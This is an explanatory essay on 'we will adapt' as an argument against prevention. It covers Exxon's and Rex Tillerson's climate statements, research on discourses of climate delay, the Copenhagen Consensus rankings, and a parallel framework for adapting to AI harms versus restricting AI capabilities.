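# "We will adapt" as an argument against prevention in climate policy and AI policy

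## Preventing a harm, adapting to it, and arguing for delay

Climate policy has two main branches. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse-gas emissions so that less warming occurs, and adaptation means reducing the harm from the warming that does occur. For example, if a coastal city's power company replaces a coal plant with wind turbines, that is mitigation, and the sea will eventually rise very slightly less on every coast in the world. A sea wall is a form of adaptation. The sea rises just as far, but fewer streets flood, and most of the benefit stays in the city that paid for the wall.

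For years, some oil executives, economists and free-market think tanks have argued that societies should mainly adapt to climate change rather than cut emissions sharply. Rex Tillerson made a version of this argument in 2012, when he ran ExxonMobil. Critics see the argument as a way to delay emissions cuts, while defenders think it is often correct. People now disagree in a similar way about AI policy. Some want to limit which AI systems companies build and release, while others would rather prepare society for whatever systems arrive.

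The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines mitigation and adaptation slightly more broadly than everyday usage does. In *Annex I*, the glossary to its 2023 synthesis report, mitigation also includes enlarging the "sinks" that take greenhouse gases out of the air, such as forests, and adaptation also includes taking advantage of any opportunities a changed climate brings. Neither addition matters much to the dispute, which is about emissions and harm.

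### Why nearly all experts want both

The IPCC's *Headline Statements*, the main conclusions of the same synthesis report, support two reasons for combining mitigation with adaptation. The first is that mitigation is too slow to work alone. The average surface temperature in 2011–2020 was already 1.1°C above its level in 1850–1900, and even deep, rapid and sustained emissions cuts would take up to about two decades to slow the warming discernibly. In the meantime, anyone who plants crops or insures houses has to deal with the warming that those cuts won't prevent. The second reason is that adaptation measures that work today will become less effective as warming increases, and some ecosystems and regions have already reached the limits of adaptation.

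Those limits are hard when no adaptive action can avoid intolerable risks, and soft when options may exist but people cannot currently get them. Money and better government can in principle move a soft limit, but some people have already reached one. According to Down To Earth's *Adaptation limit reached in some parts of the world*, they include small-scale farmers and households along some low-lying coasts. The same article quotes Aditi Mukherjee of CGIAR, an agricultural research network, on "the myth of endless adaptation". She argued that because adaptation becomes less effective at higher temperatures, its limits are a reason for mitigation.

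Adaptation is also expensive. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports the latest UN Environment Programme estimates, which say that developing countries will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035 and that they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in international public finance for adaptation in 2024. The comparison probably overstates the gap, since these countries also spend their own money, but the need is about ten times the finance received, so the gap would be large even if the estimates were well off. The IPCC concludes that funding for both adaptation and mitigation would have to rise many-fold to meet climate goals. Specialists now disagree mostly about the balance between the two.

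### Adapting as well, and adapting instead

Someone who says "we must adapt" may therefore be making a claim that almost nobody disputes. The contested claim, here called the adapt-instead argument, is that adaptation should replace mitigation. The two claims can be hard to tell apart in a speech, because a speaker can praise sea walls at length without saying whether emissions should fall.

The adapt-instead argument has some basis, because good adaptation makes mitigation somewhat less urgent. Suppose that each degree of warming would cost a country $10 billion a year, and that the country expects three degrees. If sea walls, hardier crops and air conditioning halve the cost of every degree, the yearly loss falls from $30 billion to $15 billion, and the value of preventing one degree falls from $10 billion a year to $5 billion.

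Preventing the extra degree is still worth $5 billion a year, so mitigation may be worthwhile, depending on what it costs. The $5 billion figure also depends on the walls and crops working as well at three degrees as at one, an assumption the IPCC rejects. If adaptation does nothing to reduce the damage from the third degree, preventing that degree is again worth the full $10 billion. The disagreement is therefore largely about the cost of cutting emissions and how quickly adaptation stops working as the temperature rises, and people can differ about both in good faith.

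### A catalogue of delay arguments

Critics of the adapt-instead argument often group it with other arguments for delay. The best-known description of this group, *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020), lists twelve arguments that, unlike climate denial, accept that climate change exists but justify doing nothing, or too little, about it. William Lamb, a social scientist and the lead author, writes in *A brief history of Discourses of Climate Delay* that the idea began around 2019, when he and his colleagues kept hearing politicians and commentators say they understood the science and then almost immediately disparage the policies meant to address climate change.

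Lamb and his co-authors sorted the twelve arguments by asking which of four questions each one answers with a "no".

| Question | Group | Arguments in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Consumers should change their own habits; other countries or industries emit more; others will take advantage of whoever moves first |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | New technology will soon cut emissions; fossil fuels are part of the solution; our targets and record are already good; governments should use only voluntary measures |
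| Is mitigation desirable, given the costs? | Emphasise the downsides | Climate policy burdens workers and the poor; it threatens basic living standards; ambitious policy would lose public support |
| Is mitigation still possible? | Surrender | Society cannot change that much; it is already too late |

*How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020), a plain-language account of the research, quotes an example of such an argument from the parliamentary group of the Alternative for Germany, a right-wing nationalist party. The group argued that even fully meeting Germany's emissions goal would lower the world's temperature by at most 0.000653°C. Whether or not that figure is right, one country's effect is bound to look small. But people in almost any country could offer the same excuse, and together those countries produce a large share of the world's emissions.

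Lamb and colleagues do not list adaptation separately among their twelve discourses of climate delay. They mention it under "surrender", as what people can still do after giving up on prevention. Some people believe that society cannot change, so it can only give in or adapt. Others believe that catastrophe is already certain, so the only response left is to adapt or, in religious versions, to trust in God. The paper's example of the second view is a *New Yorker* opinion piece arguing that preparing for a climate apocalypse starts with admitting that nobody can prevent it.

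That placing fits only part of the adapt-instead argument. Executives and economists who recommend adaptation seldom despair of prevention. They more often claim that it costs too much and that richer societies with better technology will cope, which combines a "no" to the question about costs with optimism about technology. Lamb and colleagues quote Bjørn Lomborg, president of the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks policies by cost and benefit, under the downsides of climate policy. He argues that the rapid exit from fossil fuels that many campaigners want would hold back economic growth, which has allowed billions of people to escape poverty. Climate physics can do much to refute the claim that it is too late for prevention, but is not enough by itself to refute the claim that prevention isn't worth the money.

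The catalogue helps a reader recognise a type of argument, but other research is needed to establish whether that type is common or has ever held up a law. The co-authors drew up a first list from their own expert judgement, then refined the categories against a systematic sample of written testimony on climate and clean-energy bills, which the Massachusetts legislature received between 2013 and 2018, and a selection of news articles and media content from Germany, the United Kingdom, Norway and the United States. They describe the result as expansive but not necessarily exhaustive, and say they cannot judge how often people use these arguments or who uses them. Lamb has since written that the article "does not contain significant empirical research".

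"Discourses of Climate Delay" generally avoids assuming bad motives, noting that delay arguments "often contain partial truths and may be put forward in good faith". In the paper's account, a legitimate concern becomes a delay argument when it misrepresents rather than clarifies, stirs up hostility rather than consensus, or implies that action is impossible. But the paper also describes arguments that redirect responsibility as statements that "purposefully evade" it, and Lamb's plain-language account defines all delay arguments by their "purpose, or effect" of limiting climate action. Purpose and effect can occur separately, since a sincere economist may stall a carbon tax and a cynical lobbyist may persuade nobody. In published replies, critics of the article made the related point that the same words can mean different things from different speakers.

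A delay argument accepts that a problem exists but justifies doing little or nothing about its source, whatever the speaker's motive. Strategic use is the narrower case in which someone makes such an argument to block a policy they oppose on other grounds, without believing the argument or meaning to act on it.

### The same distinction in AI policy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between preventing harms from AI and adapting to them. Prevention consists of "capability-modifying interventions", which change what AI systems can do or how those abilities spread. Adaptation takes the abilities and their spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. They compare modifying capabilities to cutting emissions, because both tackle the risk at its source.

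Their framework follows a chain of events in which developers build a capability, users get access to it, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to break into a company's systems by sending messages tailored to particular employees. An AI model can write such messages automatically.

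At the first two links, a developer could decline to build a model with certain dangerous abilities, train it to refuse such requests, or release it in stages. Measures at the later links are adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance reduces the number of criminals who try, for example when companies make their employees' contact details harder to find or courts punish offenders. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training, automatic warnings and tight limits on who may open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage if a criminal gets in. For example, false documents planted on the company's servers make the stolen material worth less.

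The closest AI counterpart to mitigation is restriction, meaning a rule or commitment that limits which AI capabilities developers build, release or spread. Capability modification is slightly broader, since a company may train a model to refuse harmful requests without any rule or commitment requiring it to. Adaptation can also involve law. Bernardi and colleagues count criminal penalties for election interference as adaptation, along with limits on automated decisions in high-stakes industries and government roles. A person who prefers adaptation to restriction may therefore still want a lot of regulation.

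Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, not a replacement for it. They argue that adaptation is needed because restriction becomes harder as training costs fall and more groups can build powerful models, because safeguards fail, and because blocking a capability also blocks its good uses. They recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages, a form of restriction that gives society more time to build defences and adapt. They also want societies to build resilience, by which they mean the capacity to adapt. Other writers use the word more broadly, to include absorbing a harm and recovering from it.

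The comparison with climate is imperfect. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's role in a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than that of greenhouse gases. AI may also create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage could be irreversible. These are reasons to doubt that adaptation will keep up, but it is also hard to know what to restrict if nobody can foresee the harm. Restricting AI can also sacrifice benefits that switching to clean energy preserves. Electricity from a wind turbine runs the same refrigerator as electricity from coal, but an AI model stripped of its knowledge of virology, an example from the paper, is less useful to medical students and to scientists fighting disease.

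### Is it right, is it meant, and what does it do?

When somebody says "we will adapt", people in both debates tend to conflate three questions: whether the argument is right, whether the speaker means it, and how it affects policy. Each question needs its own evidence.

Whether the argument is right depends on costs, benefits and how far adaptation can go, so the most direct evidence is economists' estimates and the record of adaptation limits. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, describe two further checks: comparing a claim with established facts, and examining its reasoning for fallacies or hidden premises. They acknowledge that both are hard to apply to arguments about policy. Many such claims rest on values or hypothetical futures, which cannot be checked against facts, and a hedged claim, such as that the evidence for carbon taxes is limited and uncertain,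 leaves little to refute by logic.

Lamb and Mattila separate motive, which is internal and cannot be observed, from intent, which an outsider can judge with more or less confidence from what a speaker does. They look at whether the speaker stands to gain, whether the speaker's conduct matches the words, and what the speaker has argued in the past. The obvious sources of evidence are internal company documents, votes and budgets. However, a finding of intent, as Lamb and Mattila define it, already presupposes that the speaker is spreading misinformation, so it cannot prove that the argument is false. An oil executive might be right that adaptation is enough, even if the executive would profit from that being true.

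Researchers have to study audiences to learn what effect the argument has. Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, wrote 48 survey items to match the twelve delay arguments and put them to a representative sample of 1,580 people in the United States. Beliefs in line with most of the arguments were widespread, and some were more closely related to people's views on climate policy than others. Such a survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the policy views came first, since people who already dislike climate policy may then pick up reasons for disliking it. An experiment can test the argument's effect on opinion by showing it to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' support for emissions cuts. But a shift in opinion among volunteers would not show that the argument delays laws, which requires evidence from legislatures.

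## What oil executives said, and what their companies did

Rex Tillerson made his best-known statement about adaptation in answer to a hostile question. In June 2012, as ExxonMobil's chief executive, he gave a talk on North American oil and gas at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank. David Fenton, an audience member, told him that burning all the reserves he had described would be disastrous for future generations, and asked what he was going to do about it. Tillerson's full reply, in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series* transcript, is more qualified than the few words people usually quote.

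### Tillerson's answer, step by step

Tillerson accepted that rising carbon dioxide emissions will warm the planet. But he said the amount of warming was very hard to predict because scientists could not model clouds or aerosols (fine particles in the air), so nobody could say how dire the consequences would be. He was right about the warming and partly right about the models. Clouds and aerosols are among their largest sources of uncertainty, but models do represent both, imperfectly, and have predicted average temperatures well. *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* (Matthews and Eaton, 2023), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cites a study in *Science* which found that Exxon's own modellers had predicted warming precisely since the 1970s. A charity that finances lawsuits against Exxon helped pay for that study.

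Tillerson then said that forecasts of sea-level rise were "all over the map", but that, judged by a reasonable scientific approach, the consequences were "manageable". Calling them manageable is partly a value judgement. Engineers can estimate how many homes a given rise would flood, but people have to decide whether that loss is acceptable, and the owners of those homes may disagree with everyone else.

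He called for more policy effort on adaptation and asked, without giving a date, what people would want to do if the sea rose by four or six inches. The IPCC's 2007 assessment, then the latest, projected a rise of roughly 7 to 23 inches by the 2090s, not counting the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow faster. Six inches was a reasonable figure for the middle of the century but low for the end.

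If the models are as weak as he said, the sea could rise by much more than six inches, so he had no grounds for planning around a low figure. Suppose a coastal region is equally likely to face a six-inch rise, which would cost it $1 billion, or a three-foot rise, which would cost it $20 billion. The expected cost is $10.5 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the larger rise. When damage grows faster than the hazard, as in this example, uncertainty strengthens the case for prevention.

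Tillerson supported his optimism with history. Humans have spent their "entire existence adapting", he said, so "we will adapt to this", including to changes in where crops grow. He also said, "It's an engineering problem, and it has engineering solutions." The history is correct but doesn't prove much, because a species can survive a change that ruins many of its members. A grain trader can adapt to a shift in growing areas far more easily than a farmer who owns one field. The limits of adaptation that the IPCC describes also suggest that parts of the problem currently have no affordable engineering solution.

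He also rejected the "fear factor" behind the demand that "we just have to stop this". But in the next sentence he said that "we have to be efficient and we have to manage it", and that people "also" needed to work out how to adapt. Taken literally, he was asking people both to manage the problem and to adapt to it. Earlier in the talk he had cited a fall of almost 8% in US emissions since 2006, due largely to power companies switching from coal to natural gas. Later he praised energy efficiency but objected to government mandates, which he thought inhibited innovation.

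*ExxonMobil's Rex Tillerson*, a hostile commentary on the talk in the environmental magazine Grist, paraphrased him as willing to "take that risk of apocalypse" and leave humanity to adapt. That omits the emissions cuts he favoured, which would come from efficiency and cheap gas. How far his position differs from the argument for adapting instead depends on how much those measures could achieve, and Exxon's own planners doubted that efficiency would be enough. In January 2009, according to Matthews and Eaton, the planning manager Scott Nauman wrote that global emissions would keep rising "despite aggressive efficiency gains". Weeks later, Tillerson added a line to a draft speech, calling efficiency gains the most cost-effective step available. Both statements can be true, because the most cost-effective step may still be inadequate, but an audience that heard only about efficiency probably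 wouldn't guess that Exxon expected emissions to keep rising.

Alan Murray, the journalist chairing the event, then asked whether climate change was one of the generation's top five challenges or "way overblown". *For Tillerson, climate change is an 'engineering problem'* (Hulac and Chemnick, 2016) reports that Tillerson denied it was the greatest challenge, and combines this answer with the "engineering problem" line from his reply to Fenton. In the transcript he says "no" and then immediately calls it a great challenge, so he may have been rejecting the word "overblown". He did say that other priorities were much more pressing, arguing that billions of people lived in abject poverty and that giving them access to fossil fuels would save millions of lives.

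Energy poverty is a serious problem, and reasonable people can hold values that rank it above climate change. It is a good reason to let poor countries burn more fuel for longer, but it has much less bearing on whether the United States should burn less. Poor people are also the least able to pay for sea walls or hardier crops.

### Whether the theme has lasted

Tillerson came back to these points at shareholder meetings. At the 2013 meeting, he called climate change a "serious risk" but said that the ability to project the future remained very limited (Breaking Energy, 2013). He also asked what good it was to save the planet if humanity suffered, according to Hulac and Chemnick. *Exxon CEO takes on shareholders who want emissions cut*, a news item on the website of ICCR, an investor coalition, quotes him asking at one of the meetings, "What if everything I'm doing doesn't work?" In 2015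 he told shareholders that mankind had an "enormous capacity to deal with adversity" and that solutions would present themselves as the challenges became clear.

The worry that emissions cuts might fail is a good reason to adapt as well as cut. But the 2015 remark also implies that people can wait. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and emissions cuts work slowly, so a society that waits for clarity will have to live with much of the damage. Waiting makes sense for a hazard that recedes soon after people respond to it.

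Tillerson's predecessor, Lee Raymond, had argued that delay would do no harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015) quotes him telling energy executives in Beijing in 1997 that temperatures in the middle of the next century were "highly unlikely" to depend on whether governments acted then or 20 years later. Tillerson instead conceded that there would be harm and argued that people could handle it.

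Industry figures still use parts of Tillerson's 2012 argument. Chris Wright ran Liberty Energy, a fracking company, before he became US energy secretary in 2025. In the foreword to a climate report that his department published that July, he called climate change a challenge rather than a catastrophe. Like Tillerson, he accepted that climate change is real but ranked global energy poverty as the greater threat.

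ExxonMobil has put more emphasis on technology for cutting emissions under Darren Woods, who became chief executive in 2017. Matthews and Eaton reported in 2023 that the company planned to spend about $3.4 billion a year on lower-emission businesses and on cutting its own and other companies' emissions. It also planned capital spending of up to $25 billion a year, mostly on oil and gas.

Dennis Clare, who advises developing countries on climate issues, told Hulac and Chemnick that fossil-fuel companies generally prefer adaptation because it "requires less changing from them and more changing from others". This plausibly describes the companies' interests, but it doesn't show whether their executives believed what they said. Some of the evidence on that question comes from what the companies built.

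### Higher decks and stronger pipelines

In the 1990s, while oil companies campaigned against emissions limits, their engineers were preparing for a warmer world. The *Los Angeles Times* investigation gives several examples:

- In 1989 Shell said that it was redesigning a $3 billion North Sea gas platform because sea levels were going to rise. The original deck stood 30 metres above the water, and the company decided to raise it by a metre or two.
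- In 1994 engineers working on Europipe, a gas pipeline to the German coast whose owners included Shell and Exxon, recommended protection against more frequent storms.
- Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999, designed its Sable gas project off Nova Scotia for a possible half-metre rise in water level over 25 years. In newspaper advertisements in 1997, the company argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify mandatory action.

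Half a metre is about 20 inches, more than three times the larger of Tillerson's two figures. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Mobil's engineers were probably allowing for a bad case rather than making a forecast. A rise of half a metre in 25 years would have been several times faster than the actual rise since then. Alan Jeffers, an ExxonMobil spokesman, told the newspaper that companies planning large projects routinely consider both likely and unlikely risks, and that doing so was consistent with speaking publicly about the limits of scientific knowledge. Romke Bijker, who co-wrote the Europipe specifications, said the climate protections were included partly to persuade German authorities to approve the pipeline.

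Jeffers's reply explains the engineering better than it explains the advertisements. Mobil treated an uncertain hazard as a reason to spend money on its own installations, but told the public that the same uncertainty was a reason for governments to hold back. The most likely explanation is cost, since a higher deck makes one platform somewhat more expensive, whereas a limit on emissions cuts sales of the company's product. William O'Keefe, who chaired the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that fought emissions limits, saw nothing inconsistent in the companies' conduct. He said the group's members were certain that mandatory cuts would cause unemployment and raise energy prices.

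Oil companies could even gain from warming in the Arctic. *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that researchers at Exxon and its Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil, were studying how to adapt their operations there while Exxon's board maintained that projections of future effects were "very unclear". *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026) quotes a 1992 paper on drilling in the Beaufort Sea, which concluded that offshore operations would become "easier and less costly" if ice conditions became less severe as predicted.

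Regunberg, who supports the lawsuits against oil companies, presents the paper as evidence of concealment, but some of this work was public. In 1991 Ken Croasdale, the senior ice researcher at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, told an engineering conference that any major development with a life of 30 or 40 years would need to assess the effects of warming.

These records are strong evidence against the industry's claim in the 1990s that the science was too uncertain to act on. They are consistent with what Tillerson said in 2012, since a company that raises its decks is doing what he recommended. They also help explain why "manageable" may have seemed an obvious description to him. An oil company can add a metre of steel to a platform and might find the Arctic easier to drill, but few coastal homeowners can adapt as easily.

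### What Exxon's researchers wrote about adaptation

Exxon's staff were discussing adaptation more than thirty years before Tillerson's answer. In December 1980 two of its researchers, Henry Shaw and P. P. McCall, wrote a forecast on the greenhouse effect. They thought doubling carbon dioxide would most likely warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and would dramatically affect soil moisture and farming. They also reported a workshop's conclusion that society could adapt, and that some of the measures it examined would cost no more than a few per cent of national output in the mid-21st century. The workshop's sponsors included the US Department of Energy, so this optimism did not start at Exxon.

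The forecast is now part of a lawsuit in which the Massachusetts attorney general accuses ExxonMobil of deceiving consumers and investors. In *Affidavit of Justin Anderson* (2020), the company's lawyer told the court that the attorney general had quoted this and other internal papers selectively. He said the state had used the forecast to show that Exxon thought climate change was akin to threats such as nuclear holocaust. Shaw and McCall had reported the workshop's view that climate change was less significant than a nuclear holocaust or world famine, so Anderson was right about that passage. Franta (2018), a critic of the industry, quotes the same comparison as a grim consolation, next to Exxon's warning of "potentially catastrophic events".

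For several other papers, Anderson sets out both the attorney general's reading and the passages that he says the state left out:

| Exxon paper | The attorney general's point | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to a national air-quality commission, December 1980 | Action that waits for measurable effects would probably come too late | Leading scientists had advised Congress not to narrow its energy options yet |
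| Memo by Roger Cohen, August 1981 | Warming could be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of humanity | Effects by 2030 would probably be "well short of catastrophic" |
| Briefing by M. B. Glaser, November 1982 | Preventing the effects would require major cuts in fossil-fuel use, and the effects might be irreversible | Serious problems were unlikely before the late 21st century, so big changes in energy use were premature |
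| Presentation by Henry Shaw, March 1984 | Sharp cuts in fossil-fuel use could avoid the problem | The general consensus was that society had enough time to adapt through technology |

The two readings are mostly compatible. Exxon's researchers expected substantial warming, but thought the worst of it was decades away and saw time for more study. Shaw's 1984 presentation is very close to Tillerson's later argument, and Shaw cited studies by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Academy of Sciences in support. In 2015 Tillerson, then chief executive, told shareholders that he expected solutions to appear once the challenges were clear. That is harder to reconcile with Shaw's 1980 comments, which passed on a warning from a workshop that waiting for measurable effects could leave too little time, though not every participant necessarily shared that view.

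Exxon's staff also wrote about the company's financial interest. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's history, quoted a 1980 communications plan in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. According to the plan, the company's carbon dioxide research mattered because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". In 1988 Frank Sprow, then head of corporate research, warned colleagues in a memo that a worldwide consensus for action could have "substantial negative impacts on Exxon". He wrote that any additional greenhouse research should aim to protect the value of the company's oil, gas and coal and preserve its business options. Sprow told Matthews and Eaton that Exxon adopted the memo as policy.

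Tillerson's private remarks were fairly close to his public ones. According to documents Matthews and Eaton reviewed, he told an Exxon researcher that an IPCC scenario with more than 4°C of warming was "not credible". In April 2015 he told the board that the international target of 2°C was "something magical", asked who could say that 2.5°C was not good enough, and said the necessary cuts would be very expensive. These remarks suggest that he meant what he told Fenton about weak models and really did think prevention cost too much. Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, replied that 2°C could be affordable for the world even if it did not have the right costs and benefits for Exxon.

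Other evidence raises more doubt about his candour. In 2011 Tillerson wanted the words "weather extremes and storms" removed from a draft disclosure about carbon emissions. His chief of staff wrote in an email that Tillerson thought even mentioning a possible link between climate change and weather might give the idea too much credibility. In December 2015, eight months after his comments about the 2°C target, ExxonMobil publicly supported the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below that level.

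Tillerson declined to comment on the documents. Woods said they looked bad out of context and that the colleagues he had worked with were "people of good intent". He also said the old emails no longer mattered because Exxon was building a business to reduce emissions.

### Support for a carbon tax

Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, though a company that wanted only adaptation would have little reason to support a tax on its own product. He didn't mention the tax in his reply to Fenton. ExxonMobil's *Climate Change and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2017), a confidential briefing for the chairman's annual meeting, similarly stated that a uniform, economy-wide cost on emissions would be more economically effective than mandates or standards. It also supported continued US membership of the Paris Agreement, while noting that outside assessments found countries' pledges too weak to meet the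 agreement's goal.

ExxonMobil's staff took the same position in the confidential briefing as the company did in public. But the briefing is weak evidence of what they believed, since much of it consists of "key messages" for an executive who was about to face shareholders.

In June 2021 Unearthed, a journalism unit run by Greenpeace UK, released a secretly recorded video call with Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington who thought he was talking to a recruiter. McCoy said a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. McCoy apologised, and Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, condemned the comments, said they did not represent the company's position, and repeated its support for carbon pricing.

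If McCoy was right, ExxonMobil's support for the tax was a clear case of strategic use. His job was to present the company's positions to Congress, so he was well placed to know how it used them. But he was one employee trying to impress a supposed recruiter, and Woods said that McCoy had no part in developing company policy. A better test would be whether ExxonMobil lobbied for particular carbon-tax bills, and how hard. McCoy's recorded remarks are also about mitigation. They cast doubt on the company's commitment to a carbon tax, but don't show whether Tillerson believed that people would adapt.

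### Evidence of motive

Courts have not settled what Exxon's executives believed, even though they can compel companies to provide documents and sworn testimony. New York's attorney general took the company to trial in 2019 for allegedly misleading investors about climate risks. In a court filing, ExxonMobil (2020) said that the state had asked the judge to dismiss its two fraud counts at the end of the trial, which the company interpreted as "effectively conceding" that the state had no evidence of intent. The judge ruled that the state had failed to prove its case, but added that nothing in his opinion absolved ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The case was about what investors knew, so neither side had to show whether adaptation would work.

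The Massachusetts case is broader. Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019) records that in 2021 a judge refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Exxon had deliberately misrepresented climate risks. The judge assessed only the state's allegations, not its evidence, and the two sides were still disputing disclosure in April 2026.

One of the state's recent filings includes a good example of evidence of insincerity. Joseph Weissman, a scientist who worked on ExxonMobil's algae biofuel programme, testified about a press release that promoted the fuel as a climate solution. Regunberg reports that Weissman called its claims "patently false" and said he had told the company so. Comparable evidence about adaptation would be a memo in which Exxon's scientists told Tillerson that people could not cope with the warming he expected, but Shaw's papers from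 the 1980s suggest that people could adapt to warming.

Anyone using these archives has to allow for who selected the documents. Plaintiffs publish the most damaging passages, and the company answers with the most reassuring ones. Matthews and Eaton worked from summaries of documents that Exxon's lawyers had judged the most significant, so they did not see everything the company had produced for New York's investigators. People in different jobs wrote the documents, and a researcher's view in 1980 is poor evidence of what a chief executive thought in 2012.

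Even with a complete archive, we might not be able to separate Tillerson's beliefs from Exxon's interests. He joined the company straight from university in 1975 and stayed until he became US secretary of state in 2017. Former executives told Matthews and Eaton that the previous generation of Exxon's leaders had influenced his views on climate change. He may have sincerely believed that people would adapt, partly because he had spent his career at a company that would lose money if governments chose prevention.

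## The Copenhagen Consensus rankings

Rex Tillerson called the consequences of warming manageable without comparing the cost of managing them with the cost of prevention. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, has been asking economists to make such comparisons since 2004 through the Copenhagen Consensus project. Its panels have repeatedly ranked carbon taxes at or near the bottom, and free-market think tanks have often cited the results.

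### How the exercise works

Each round starts with a hypothetical sum of money. In 2004, according to the Copenhagen Consensus statement of results, the organisers asked eight economists how best to advance global welfare, especially in developing countries, if governments had an extra $50 billion. Specialists had written a "challenge paper" on each of ten problems, including malnutrition, civil war and climate change, estimating what particular proposals would cost and achieve. Two other specialists criticised each paper. The economists discussed the papers with all these specialists at a week-long conference, then met in private, and each ranked the proposals. The final list ordered the proposals by their median rank.

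The panellists relied mainly on benefit-cost ratios, which divide the present value of a policy's benefits by the present value of its costs. A ratio of 2 means that each dollar of cost brings two dollars of benefit. The panellists also considered whether countries had the institutions to carry out a proposal and how urgent the need was, so the highest ratio did not guarantee the top rank.

Later rounds kept this format. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* listed 30 proposals. In 2009, its *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* listed 15, all of them responses to climate change.

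| Round | Imaginary budget | First place | Places of the main climate options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 billion | Control of HIV/AIDS | "Optimal" carbon tax 15th, Kyoto Protocol 16th, "value-at-risk" carbon tax 17th (last) |
| 2008 | $75 billion over four years | Vitamin A and zinc for children | Research on low-carbon energy 14th, research plus mitigation 29th, mitigation alone 30th (last) |
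| 2009 | Up to $250 billion a year for ten years | Research on marine cloud whitening | Energy research 2nd, planning for adaptation 5th, four carbon taxes 12th to 15th (last) |

In 2004 the panel rated all three climate proposals "bad". According to The Economist, which backed the project, this meant the panel thought their costs exceeded their benefits. The panel agreed that governments must address global warming, but thought too abrupt a shift to lower emissions was needlessly expensive. It ranked no proposal for adapting to climate change, so the 2004 list does not show how adaptation compares with mitigation.

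In 2008 low-carbon research ranked fourteenth, one place below tuberculosis treatment, where the hypothetical budget ran out. Proposals can move a long way between rounds. HIV/AIDS control came first in 2004, but HIV prevention came nineteenth in 2008. *Doing Good Efficiently*, a Project Syndicate article presenting the 2008 results, attributes the fall to progress against the disease.

The 2009 round had a panel of five, four of whom had also served in 2004. Their first choice was research on spraying seawater into the air to make clouds reflect more sunlight, a form of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming). Research on clean energy came second, on reflective particles in the upper atmosphere third, and on storing carbon fourth. "Planning for adaptation" came fifth, rated "good", and the carbon taxes took the last four places.

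The 2009 panel therefore ranked research and geoengineering above adaptation, and adaptation above carbon taxes. This only partly supports the argument for adaptation instead of prevention, because most of what the panel ranked above adaptation aims to limit warming, by making clean energy cheaper or by reflecting sunlight.

In 2012 the Copenhagen Consensus Center again convened a panel of economists, who recommended spending roughly $1 billion to study whether geoengineering is feasible. Lomborg has since focused more on development. His 2023 book *Best Things First* proposes twelve investments in poorer countries, costing about $35 billion a year, none of them a climate policy.

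### The climate paper of 2008

The economists who wrote the climate paper for the 2008 round disagreed with the panel about what their numbers meant. Yohe, Tol and colleagues (2008), in *The Challenge of Global Warming*, thought a four-year climate policy was pointless. They assumed instead that the world would spend about 0.05% of its income on the problem every year for the rest of the century and beyond, which has a present value of $800 billion. They compared three ways of using the money:

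| Policy | Present value of benefits | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation alone | $685 billion | 0.9 |
| Mitigation and energy research | $1,717 billion | 2.1 |
| Mitigation, energy research and adaptation | $2,129 billion | 2.7 |

The adaptation in the last row was a single health programme to buy bed nets and oral rehydration therapy for children in the poorest countries. It cost $1 billion of the $800 billion and added about $410 billion of benefits. Yohe and his co-authors acknowledged that this return was about ten times what that round's paper on disease had estimated for similar measures. They also declined to offer adaptation as a policy alone, because bed nets don't address the many effects of warming that are unrelated to health. The jump from 2.1 to 2.7 is therefore good evidence for protecting children from malaria and diarrhoea, but weak evidence about sea walls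 or hardier crops.

The panel ranked mitigation alone last and research plus mitigation second to last, citing the proposals' "very poor benefit/cost ratio". A ratio of 2.1 is poor only compared with other proposals. According to The Economist, the top four proposals in 2004 had returned at least ten dollars for every dollar spent.

According to the Center's statement, the panel discarded the full portfolio because nearly every other proposal on the list already included adaptation. That reason has some merit, since malaria prevention was ranked separately, in twelfth place. But the decision left the climate option with the highest ratio in the paper without a rank. Lomborg and Yohe (2008), however, wrote in *It's not about us* that the panel had ranked the full portfolio at the bottom too.

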